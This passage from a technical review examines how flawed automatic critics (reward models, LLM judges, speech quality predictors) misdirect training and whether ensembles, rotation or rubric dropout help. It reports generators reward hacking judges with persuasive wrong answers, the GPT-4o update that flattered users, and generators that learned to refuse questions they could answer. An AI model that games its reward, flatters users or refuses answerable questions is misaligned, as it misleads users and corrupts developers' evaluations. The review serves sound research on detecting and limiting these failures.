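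These differences are small, and the researchers say many of the differences between their filters could be noise. But the results give no reason to treat a high recovery rate as a sign of quality. The size of the generator had a larger effect than any filter. Unfiltered data from the smallest generator led to a score of 0.523, which filtering raised to 0.539.

### Preference data labelled by models

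In preference training, the critic picks which of two outputs the generator should imitate, rather than discarding outputs. The generator then learns any consistent bias in those choices. Gehrmann points out that researchers also often use automatic metrics to label the training data for reward models, and pay little attention to which metrics they use.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, traced one such bias, a preference for short essays, from the judge's labels into the generator. Qian wanted a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters to write less formulaic prose. The model wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts, and a language-model judge compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Qian kept the pairs on which both verdicts agreed and used most of them for DPO. Before the labelling began, the judge had correctly answered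 all 16 test comparisons with known answers, but that test did not reveal its length bias. The shorter essay won in 68% of the agreed pairs.

| Training | Pairs | Median length of essays (characters) | Win rate against untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 | – |
| DPO | 89 | 151 | 83% |
| DPO, more data and more steps | 240 | 75 | Not tested |
| DPO, only pairs of similar length | 90 | 121 | Not tested |
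| DPO with a term for imitating the winners | 240 | 156 | 77% |

The prompts asked for about 300 characters. The first run seemed successful but had already shortened the essays by a third, and the second made them far too short. The second run used more data and more training steps, so either could have caused this. Restricting the data to pairs whose lengths differed by 30 characters or less did not solve the problem. Qian suggests that the generator learned brevity along with the conversational style, because that style tends to be brief. The last version in the table adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the generator for reproducing the winning essays, which limits how far it can drift from them.

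The win rates are weak evidence of better writing because the judge was the same model that had labelled the training data. They also come from only 24 comparisons, and Qian had too few human ratings to confirm them. But the writing did improve somewhat. A simple count of repeated phrases, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, fell from 0.114 to zero after the first run.

Another judge may instead be biased towards longer answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), training on preferences labelled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than training with a simple rule that preferred the larger model's answer. A developer therefore needs to measure the direction of a particular judge's length bias before correcting for it.

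Different critics can also produce quite different datasets. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used a reward model and a language-model judge to rank the answers in a public preference collection. Their rankings differed on 10,000 prompts, and training on the reward model's selections produced better generators. The comparison covers only two critics, so it doesn't show that reward models label data better in general.

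Agreement between two judges does not show that their labels are right. Gehrmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 decide whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. The models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed 73% of the time. The models probably rely on the same features of the text.

### Repeated rounds and self-rewarding

Some developers repeat preference training, with the latest generator writing the answers for each new round. *Self-rewarding* means that the generator also acts as the critic. The simplest version uses the log probability that the generator assigns to its own answer as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for loops of this kind. Putting that reward into the formula for a generator with a KL penalty shows what an ideal round does:

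$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y|x)/\lambda} = \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\lambda}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power greater than 1, so likely answers become more likely. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40%. If $\lambda$ is 1, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the first answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model becomes almost certain of a mistake. As with rewards for agreement among a generator's current answers, nothing in the reward shows which answers are correct.

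Training can also stall when the generator judges its own answers. According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the preferred and rejected answers become more alike over successive rounds. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the two answers, so it shrinks towards zero and the generator stops learning. The paper proposes taking rejected answers from an older version of the generator and preferred answers from a temporary, more advanced one. This keeps the answers different but doesn't correct a judge that rewards the wrong features.

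With a separate reward model, two rounds may be harmless. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used a reward model to pick the best answers, trained a generator on them, then did the same with the new generator's answers. The reward rose in both rounds, and the paper reports no sign of reward hacking in the answers. But the second generator scored only 52.1 against the first in a direct comparison, where 50 means no difference. Two rounds are also few compared with the hundreds of steps it took for quality to start falling in many of the reinforcement learning experiments.

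### Speech corpora filtered by predicted MOS

Developers of speech systems collect much of their training audio from the internet and use MOS predictors to remove poor recordings. They have no standard cutoff, and Di Bernardo, Misley and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of preprocessing pipelines in the creation of in-the-wild TTS datasets* that developers haven't agreed on a predictor either. On their recordings, DNSMOS scores were closer together than NISQA scores, so a small change in the DNSMOS cutoff affected more of the data.

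A cutoff that works for one collection can be useless for another. In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) calculated that a common UTMOS cutoff of 3.0 would have discarded 98.7% of their Greek audio, including clean, professionally recorded speech. They lowered the cutoff to 1.30 based on the scores of recordings they knew to be good, and discarded 10.6%. They attribute the low scores to UTMOS's training on ratings of synthetic English. Language can't be the whole explanation, because their clean English recordings had an even lower median score (2.43) than their clean Greek ones (2.72).

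The best evidence on how filtering affects synthetic voices comes from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Raon-OpenTTS*. They trained the same text-to-speech model on different selections from 615,000 hours of English speech, with the same number of training steps each time. They made some selections using DNSMOS alone, and others by combining it with how well a speech recogniser's transcript matched the text and how much of the clip contained speech. The table shows five of the ten automatic measurements on which they ranked nine versions.

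| Data removed | Word error rate, read speech | Word error rate, varied speech | DNSMOS of generated speech | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19% | 4.30% | 3.03 | 4.9 |
| Lowest 15% by DNSMOS | 1.97% | 4.67% | 3.00 | 3.6 |
| Lowest 50% by DNSMOS | 1.98% | 5.34% | 3.02 | 4.7 |
| Lowest 15% by combined score | 2.00% | 4.46% | 3.05 | 3.4 |
| Lowest 50% by combined score | 2.32% | 4.83% | 3.01 | 4.9 |

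Kim and colleagues conclude that removing the worst 15% is better than removing half, and the average ranks support this, but the results on individual measures are less reassuring. Removing recordings with low DNSMOS scores made the generated speech easier to transcribe on a standard test of read speech, but harder to transcribe on a test that included noisy, conversational and emotional speech. Its DNSMOS barely changed, even when half the data was removed. The filter had changed the kinds of speech the model learned from. The combined 15% filter, for instance, kept 98% of one audiobook collection but only 48% of the noisier part of another corpus.

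Strict filtering often makes the data less varied. Di Bernardo and colleagues measured less variation in pitch as they raised their cutoffs, largely because the filter removed speakers with poor recordings. *Identity-Faithful Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with REAL-2MIX and VOXBLINK2-AVSE* (2026) describes a DNSMOS cutoff of 3.3 as a compromise, because a much higher one would favour studio-like recordings and sharply reduce the number of speakers. Even 3.3 may be strict, since the audiobook collections in Kim and colleagues' data averaged about 3.2, although the two projects may not have calculated DNSMOS in the same way.

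Cleaning the audio before filtering has the same risk as rewriting a rejected text. Di Bernardo and colleagues filtered 24.3 hours of Argentine Spanish at a NISQA cutoff of 3.8. They kept 5.1 hours of the original audio, but 13.2 hours when they removed noise first. Much of that gain is probably real, since noise removal improves many recordings. But the Hamburg experiments with PESQ showed that processed speech can also score better than it sounds, and Di Bernardo's team did not train voices on either version.

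Two smaller comparisons also favour moderate filtering. In *Rethinking Training Targets, Architectures and Data Quality for Universal Speech Enhancement* (2026), a speech enhancement system trained on the cleanest 629 hours of a 2,518-hour collection led early in training but later fell behind one trained on 2,506 hours. The system trained on all 2,518 hours, with no extra filtering, did worst, but it had only 12 more hours of data than the best one, so chance may have played a part. *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) enhanced a whole corpus, then dropped the recordings with the lowest confidence scores from the enhancement model. Voices trained on the remaining 80% had the highest predicted quality.

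In *Enhancing Crowdsourced Audio for Text-to-Speech Models* (2024), by contrast, a strict NISQA cutoff of 4.0 gave the best voices, as measured by automatic metrics, like the other filter comparisons described here. The paper used one MOS predictor, NISQA, to select the data and included another, UTMOS, among the metrics for evaluating the voices. If both predictors give higher scores to smooth, quiet recordings, they would agree whether or not listeners did.

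*TTSOps* (2025) describes a system that gives the predictor a larger role. The system uses it to estimate the MOS of synthetic speech for each speaker in the corpus, trains a second model to estimate that score from individual recordings, and keeps the recordings with the highest estimates. This selects data by its effect on the finished voice, which is what developers care about, but it also favors recordings that raise the score because of the predictor's errors.

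### A developer's account of a real training run

Companies rarely publish details of failures in their largest training runs. The best-known account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

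The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users rate only answers they have seen, so scoring new answers during training would normally require a model that predicts ratings. The new reward therefore probably came from a learned critic, although OpenAI does not describe how it worked.

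If so, the critic may have predicted users' approval quite accurately. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Only some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The mistake may have been to treat a user's immediate approval as a measure of the answer's quality, and a more accurate critic would not have corrected that.

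OpenAI's account can't establish how much the new reward contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The account gives no figures for the training score or for flattery, and doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the ratings.

Outsiders also can't use the account to examine the outputs or repeat the training. Companies choose which incidents to describe, so one published case doesn't show how often a critic's scores misdirect training at this scale.

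## Combining several critics

Averaging the scores of several critics reduces the effect of a flaw that only one of them has. In the three-output example from the theory section, the flawed critic gave the worst output, C, a score of 0.64 and the best output, A, only 0.62. An accurate critic gives C 0.4 and A 0.9. Averaging the two critics' scores gives 0.52 for C and 0.76 for A, so training now favours A. Averaging the flawed critic with others that have the same flaw would leave the scores unchanged, however many were added.

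An ensemble is a group of critics whose scores a developer combines into one. Its value depends on how much the critics' errors differ.

### Ways of combining scores

Suppose that $n$ critics give an output the scores $r_1$ to $r_n$, with mean $\bar r$. Developers have five main ways to combine them.

| Method | Combined score | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ | Errors that differ between critics and partly cancel | One huge overestimate can still win |
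| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | Overrating, if at least one critic scores the output fairly | One unfairly low score sinks a good output |
| Mean minus a penalty | $\bar r - \gamma \operatorname{Var}(r_i)$ | Outputs on which the critics disagree | No effect where the critics agree on a mistake |
| Majority vote | Accept if more than half accept | Errors by a minority, however large | Errors that most of the critics make |
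| Weight averaging | One network whose weights are the average of the critics' weights | Roughly the same errors as the mean, at the running cost of one critic | Needs critics fine-tuned from the same network |

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the first three methods and pointed out that the mean is not a cautious choice. Suppose five reward models, whose scores have no upper limit, each give a decent answer 6. A bad answer gets 2 from four of them and 30 from the fifth, so its mean is 7.6 and it wins. The minimum, the penalty or a vote would reject it. If scores stopped at 10, the fifth model could raise the bad answer's mean only to 3.6, and the decent answer would win.

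Stricter rules for combining judges reject more correct answers. If five judges each accept 90% of correct answers and their errors are independent, requiring all five to accept passes only 59% of correct answers, while a majority vote passes 99%.

The critics' scores also need a common scale. A reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero, so two models can rank every answer identically while one scores 20 points higher on a particular prompt. Taking the minimum would then always use the lower-scoring critic on that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small term to the reward models' training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A simpler method is to subtract each critic's average score and divide by its standard deviation.

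Ensembles also take more computation, since every output needs several scores. *Low-rank adaptation* reduces this overhead by training a small set of extra weights for each critic on top of a shared network. But according to *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), it still increases memory use and computation.

### How much error averaging removes

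Suppose that each critic's error has variance $\sigma^2$ across outputs, and that the errors of any two critics have correlation $\rho$. The error of their mean then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding critics shrinks only the second term. The table gives the share of a single critic's error variance that remains.

| Correlation between errors | 2 critics | 4 critics | 16 critics | Limit |
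|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 81% | 80% |

If critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four critics leaves 62.5% of the error variance of a single critic, and adding more critics can't reduce it below half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of critics, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of critics and $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, four critics are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2.

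Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result about the generator. They assume that the critics are drawn independently from some process, such as repeating a training run with different random seeds, and that the generator fully optimises the critics' mean score under a KL penalty. As the number of critics $n$ grows, the generator's quality approaches what it would be if it were trained against the process's average critic. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many critics.

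The theorem justifies ensembles only when the average critic matches true quality, in which case the ensemble's generator converges to the ideal one. If the process gives every critic the same bias, the generator converges to one that reflects that bias.

Afrin and Shihab analyse what happens when a developer uses the ensemble to choose the best of $K$ outputs. If the errors average zero and have light tails, like those of a normal distribution, the mean score overstates the quality of the chosen output by at most

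$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error in the normal case. The chosen output falls short of the best one available by at most twice this amount. The bound depends on the product of $v$ and $\log K$, so a wider search can use up what the extra critics gained. Four critics with a correlation of 0.5 choosing from 84 outputs have the same bound as one of them choosing from 16.

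The bound also covers a search that uses earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay as small given all the outputs and scores so far. Training a generator will probably break that condition, because each update moves the generator towards outputs the critics have just overrated.

### Agreement and shared errors

The limit in the table comes from errors that the critics share. Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part of its own, $u_i$, all independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab compare the variance of the mean's error with the average disagreement, meaning the spread of the critics' scores around their mean:

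$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of mean}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{n-1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement between critics depends only on the errors they don't share, which averaging reduces anyway. An error they all share cancels out of the differences between their scores, just as an error shared by a training judge and a reference judge cancels out of the gap between them. Critics can therefore agree closely and all be wrong, and their mean can be accurate even when they disagree a lot.

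Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error the critics share. If every critic scores confident answers two marks too high, the scores are the same as if those answers really were two marks better. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

That outside measure has errors too. If a developer subtracts a noisy reference score from each critic's score, the same noise enters every difference and looks like an error that all the critics share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two references whose errors are independent. They measure the critics' errors against each reference separately, then take the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which leaves out the noise of both references. They recommend references that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, over two closely related language models.

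#### Rules that cannot escape a shared weakness

Zhou proves a more pessimistic result for judges that accept or reject answers, assuming that every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, and that the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of persuasive ones, and the generator writes equal numbers of both. Each judge then accepts 57.5% of wrong answers overall. If their verdicts were fully independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 19% of the time. They actually do so 43% of the time, because persuasive answers usually fool all three. If training then makes every wrong answer persuasive, the figure rises to 86%.

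Zhou's theorem covers any rule for combining judges that accepts an answer when all the judges do and never changes a pass to a fail because one more judge accepts. Majority voting and unanimity both qualify. Any such rule accepts more wrong answers as they become more plausible, and it accepts almost all of them at levels of plausibility where every judge does.

The theorem doesn't cover a penalty for disagreement, because with such a penalty a very high score from one critic can lower the combined score. But the penalty helps little here, since there is no disagreement to penalise when all the critics accept.

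The assumption of a single scale of plausibility matters more. It is reasonable when every critic is a language model judging whether the same solution looks right, but not when one critic is a program that runs the code, because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the code looks. Ensembles can still be useful despite the theorem, because a panel that accepts an answer only when every member does can never accept more wrong answers than its strictest member.

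### Experiments in which combining critics helped

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models effectively reduce overoptimisation. They used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones, following the 2022 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. This gives a precise measure of quality, but critics trained on synthetic labels may make different errors from critics trained on people's choices.

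Weight averaging may give some of the same benefit with the compute of one critic. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied some of a reward model's layers several times, trained the copies to specialise, and averaged their weights to get a single ordinary network. They compared it with a single reward model, with ensembles of four reward models that used the mean score, the minimum score or a disagreement penalty, and with WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of separately trained reward models.

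When the generator trained against the single reward model, its reference score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the score also fell after its peak but ended well above where it ended with the single model. The versions that used four or six specialised copies at a time generally scored higher than the three ensembles and WARM. However, the critics in this comparison were weak. On one test of helpfulness, the single reward model picked the answer people preferred in only 44.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles picked it in about 55%. The reference evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their biases.

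#### Two qualities at once in audio

An ensemble can also combine critics that measure different things. *SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used two critics to choose among several versions of a sound generated from a written description. One critic, CLAP, measured how well each version matched the description, and the other predicted its production quality. The researchers put both scores on a common scale, averaged them to make the choice, and tested this method on 944 descriptions.

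| Basis for choosing | Match to description (CLAP) | Production quality | Separate check of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.65 | 5.73 | 90.1% |
| CLAP alone | 0.72 | 5.81 | 91.6% |
| Production quality alone | 0.67 | 6.32 | 89.5% |
| Both | 0.71 | 6.21 | 91.4% |

Choosing by one critic mostly improved the quality it measured. Choosing by both achieved most of the possible gain in each. The separate check was the probability that an audio language model would answer "yes" when asked whether the sound contained what the description specified. This probability fell slightly when production quality was the only criterion. Jung and colleagues take the drop as a sign of reward hacking, but it was hardly larger than the variation between runs.

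The experiment is good evidence that a second critic can protect a quality that the first ignores. It is weaker evidence about longer optimisation, because the system used the scores only to select outputs, not to train, and nobody ran a listening test. In UniSE's listening test, people also ranked the version trained on a combined reward first overall.

#### Learned weights

Developers can learn the critics' weights from data instead of fixing them in advance. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each with its own rubric for a quality such as truthfulness or clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the target ratings, the plain mean of all ten explained 50%, and a small neural network that combined their scores explained 58%.

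More than half of the network's advantage over the plain mean may have come from a better choice of scale, because a simple linear adjustment already reached 54%. Such an adjustment doesn't change which answer ranks highest, so it would not affect best-of-n. When the researchers distorted the judges' scores, for example by making judges too generous, the plain mean's performance fell by up to 40%, while that of the learned combinations fell much less. But the target ratings came from language models playing 14 different characters, and the researchers did not optimise a generator against any of the combinations.

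### Why differences in pretraining help

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied what kind of variety an ensemble needs. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of the same web collection each model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, using a different seed each time. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, which they combined into ensembles of five. A *pretrain ensemble* combined reward models from five different pretraining runs, while a *finetune ensemble* combined the five from a single run.

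All 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models picked the one people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

Reward models differed most on outputs that one of them had selected. When a reward model chose the best of several outputs, models from the same pretraining run also overrated its choice, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that critics from the same pretraining run are too similar for an ensemble to be very useful. Fine-tuning starts from associations the network has already learned, such as a link between a certain style and good writing. The preference data may be too limited to correct these associations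 for unfamiliar outputs, so critics that began with the same associations tend to make the same mistakes on those outputs.

A larger reward model served as the reference evaluator in tests of the ensembles. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases with a single critic, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. The method of combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum did worse overall.

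Pretrain ensembles also had a clear advantage in reinforcement learning. The reference score eventually fell in many runs with single critics or finetune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles it fell only when the critics were the smallest models. However, the reference evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the critics. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, showed more overoptimisation.

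#### Habits that every critic rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the generator had learned from the pretrain ensembles.

- On requests for help, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
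- When the critics rewarded factual accuracy in news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

The generator also learned most of these habits when trained against individual critics, so the critics shared the errors and combining their scores could not correct them. On the news task, pretrain ensembles were hardly better than finetune ensembles, probably because every critic rewarded the same simple strategy.

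An ensemble of critics can detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad outputs in its training data, where the critics' scores differ. Far from that data, the critics can all extend the same pattern, such as scoring longer summaries higher, and give similar but wrong scores.

### Ensembles that failed

Rentschler and Roberts tried an ensemble after their generator's accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed when it was trained with itself as the judge. The training score became the average of four judges' log probabilities that an answer was correct. The judges were the generator itself and one frozen model from each of the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

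Averaging logarithms lets one judge's low score pull the combined score down sharply. If three judges put the probability at 99% and the fourth at 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 31%. The score rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator returned to formulaic solutions that most of the judges scored highly.

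In speech, too, the faint signal that Ochiai and colleagues used raised the average score of four MOS predictors without improving the sound.

#### Three families that had to agree

Zhou tested a stricter rule on answers from the 4-billion-parameter generator that had learned to score well with its own judge. A wrong answer passed only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it.

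| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, as measured | 44% | 55% |

In the run where the panel did best, it accepted 55% of wrong answers after training. Independent judges with the same individual rates would have accepted 47%. The panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone, and it accepted only about 64% of correct answers, so its verdict was weak evidence of whether an answer was right. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers.

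The correlation between the judges explains only part of this failure. Even if the judges had been independent, nearly half of the wrong answers would have passed, because two of the three judges each accepted more than 90% of them. The correlation made a larger difference before training, when it raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 24% to 44%.

After the generator was trained against the panel, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of questions, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the generator had learned to write errors that would persuade judges in general.

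A panel did better on programs from a generator that had not been trained against any judge. The strictest of three judges accepted 26% of the programs that failed their tests, and requiring all three to accept a program lowered this to 16%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been only about 7%.

#### A majority that rejected the same right answers

Yue and Vance found that judges also tend to reject the same right answers. They set four judges from different companies to accept only 35% of the untrained generator's answers to one set of questions. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge and generator.

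They then trained generators on the majority verdict of five judges, set to the same strictness. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the Qwen generator refused to name 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the Llama generator refused 95%. With single judges, Qwen had refused 53% to 82% and Llama 89% to 98%, so the majority vote did not reduce refusals.

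Yet the majority vote was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 on Qwen's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges, and 0.90 on Llama's answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.87. Voting removed scattered errors but kept the ones that formed a pattern, which were the ones the generators could learn.

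A developer could use the better accuracy to set a more lenient cutoff. Yue and Vance relaxed the majority rule until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a moderate setting. It then rejected two to four of the 12 capitals, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a generator with the relaxed rule, but their other experiments suggest that fewer rejections would have preserved more of the category.

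### Choosing critics that make different errors

The formula for correlated errors implies that a less accurate critic can be the better addition to an ensemble. Suppose the first critic's error has a variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate critic and averaging the two scores reduces the variance to 0.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding a critic with an error variance of 2 instead reduces it to 0.75 if the two critics' errors are uncorrelated.

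Coming from different companies is weak evidence that critics make unrelated errors. Zhou's panel came from three model families and Yue and Vance's judges came from several companies, yet the judges within each group shared many mistakes. A larger model of the same kind is not much safer, since Zhou's 14-billion-parameter judge accepted most of the wrong answers that the smaller ones had accepted. Capability can still matter. When Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet as the only judge, at its normal strictness, the generators refused none of the former capitals they had known.

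Combining critics trained on different data has better support. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, even changing the random seed and the sample of web text made the reward models more useful together. But the models were still trained on the same human preferences, and all of them rewarded lists and long summaries. PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, detected declines in quality that the larger reward model trained on them had missed.

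Critics can also differ in the evidence they see. Bhattacharjee and colleagues filtered data with two critics, only one of which could read the source passage, and each critic accepted most of the samples that the other rejected. Rentschler and Roberts gave their judge the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, which largely prevented the collapse that four judges without answers had failed to stop. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable.

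The third useful difference between critics is how they check an output. Running code, looking up a citation and transcribing a recording with a speech recogniser can all give wrong results, but a more confident tone won't change the first two, and a smoother voice won't put a missing word into the transcript. Each check covers only part of what makes an output good, so a developer may still need a judge for the rest. It is worth measuring how correlated the critics' errors are on outputs from a generator already trained against one of them, because critics that seem independent on ordinary outputs may fail together on those.

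## Changing the critic during training

A developer can change the critic during training, rather than score every output with a whole ensemble, in the hope that the generator won't have time to learn any one critic's flaws. In random rotation, the developer draws a critic from a fixed set at each training step. In phased switching, the generator trains against one critic for a long stretch and then against another. In retraining, the developer keeps one critic but updates it on the generator's latest outputs. Only retraining can add new information about which outputs are good, because the other two methods use critics that don't change.

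### Drawing a critic at random

Random rotation is a cheaper and noisier way of averaging. If each of $n$ critics is equally likely to score an output, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_I(x,y)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x,y) = \bar r(x,y)$$

which is the mean score an ensemble would give. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, the update is proportional to the score, so the average update is the same too. The developer pays for one score per output instead of $n$. In return, the score depends on which critic happened to come up, and the variance this adds is the critics' disagreement about that output. Much of this noise averages out over many steps, but an error that all the critics share does not, just as in an ensemble.

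Rotation also fails to stop some tricks that work on only part of the set of critics. Suppose four critics each give an honest answer 6, and a trick raises the score to 7 with three of them but lowers it to 4 with the fourth. The trick averages 6.25 over a full rotation, so training reinforces it. An ensemble that took the minimum score would give the trick 4 and discourage it, but would have to run all four critics on every output.

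#### The effect of GRPO's scaling

GRPO alters this result slightly because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Under rotation, it does this separately for each critic, so a critic whose scores vary widely has no more influence than the others. In the earlier example of five reward models, four preferred a decent answer to a bad one, but the fifth overrated the bad answer so much that it had the higher mean score. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between them. Under rotation, the decent answer's average advantage is therefore (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so training favors it, as a majority vote would.

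The same scaling can magnify trivial differences. If the critic drawn scores four answers 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, their advantages are about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7. That 0.1 difference would hardly matter in an average of several critics' scores. Scaling also doesn't help if every critic scores the same flawed answer highest, because that answer gets the largest advantage whichever critic is drawn.

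The same critic must score all the answers in a group. Otherwise, answers scored by a lenient critic would look better than those scored by a strict one, and leniency would no longer cancel out within the group.

*AgentTune* (2026) describes a toolkit for training language models to use tools, and lists a form of rotation among its defences against reward hacking. The toolkit draws the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a generator can't fit one fixed prompt. In one mode, the judge ranks all the answers to a task in a single call, which keeps them comparable. In the other, it scores each answer independently, so answers to the same task could be judged with different prompts. In both modes, a generator can still fit the average of the prompts, and the judge probably makes many of the same errors whichever prompt it gets.

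The evidence for rotating whole judges is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a controlled test that trains one generator against a fixed judge or ensemble and another against the same judges in random order.

### Rubric dropout

The closest test varies the criteria in a rubric but keeps the same judge. In rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, usually about 30% or 50%, but always kept at least three. They calculated the score from the remaining criteria. The judge still marked the full rubric in one call, so the method did not change the amount of judging.

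All 16 answers to a prompt shared one mask, or selection of criteria, and the mask changed only between steps. With separate masks, one answer could lose marks on a criterion that wasn't applied to another.

Yang and colleagues prove a result much like the one for rotation. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, an answer's expected advantage before GRPO's scaling is $1-f$ times its advantage under the full rubric. On average, then, dropout favours the same answers as before. It works only through the noise it adds, which has a variance of

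$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's mark on that criterion and the group's average mark. Suppose that $f$ is 0.5 and that two answers are each 4 weighted marks above their group's average. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four criteria that contribute 1 mark each, the standard deviation is only 1. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies a single criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

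The table shows the reference judge's scores for the generator with 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 | Science, fall from peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

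The largest gain was 7 points, in science, from dropping half the criteria. But dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline from the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak, near step 200, would have scored 67.5%, 10 points above the late average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a reference evaluator, so dropout is most useful to developers who don't have one.

Gains on medical questions were at most 3 points, and the smallest generator gained nothing on them from 50% dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

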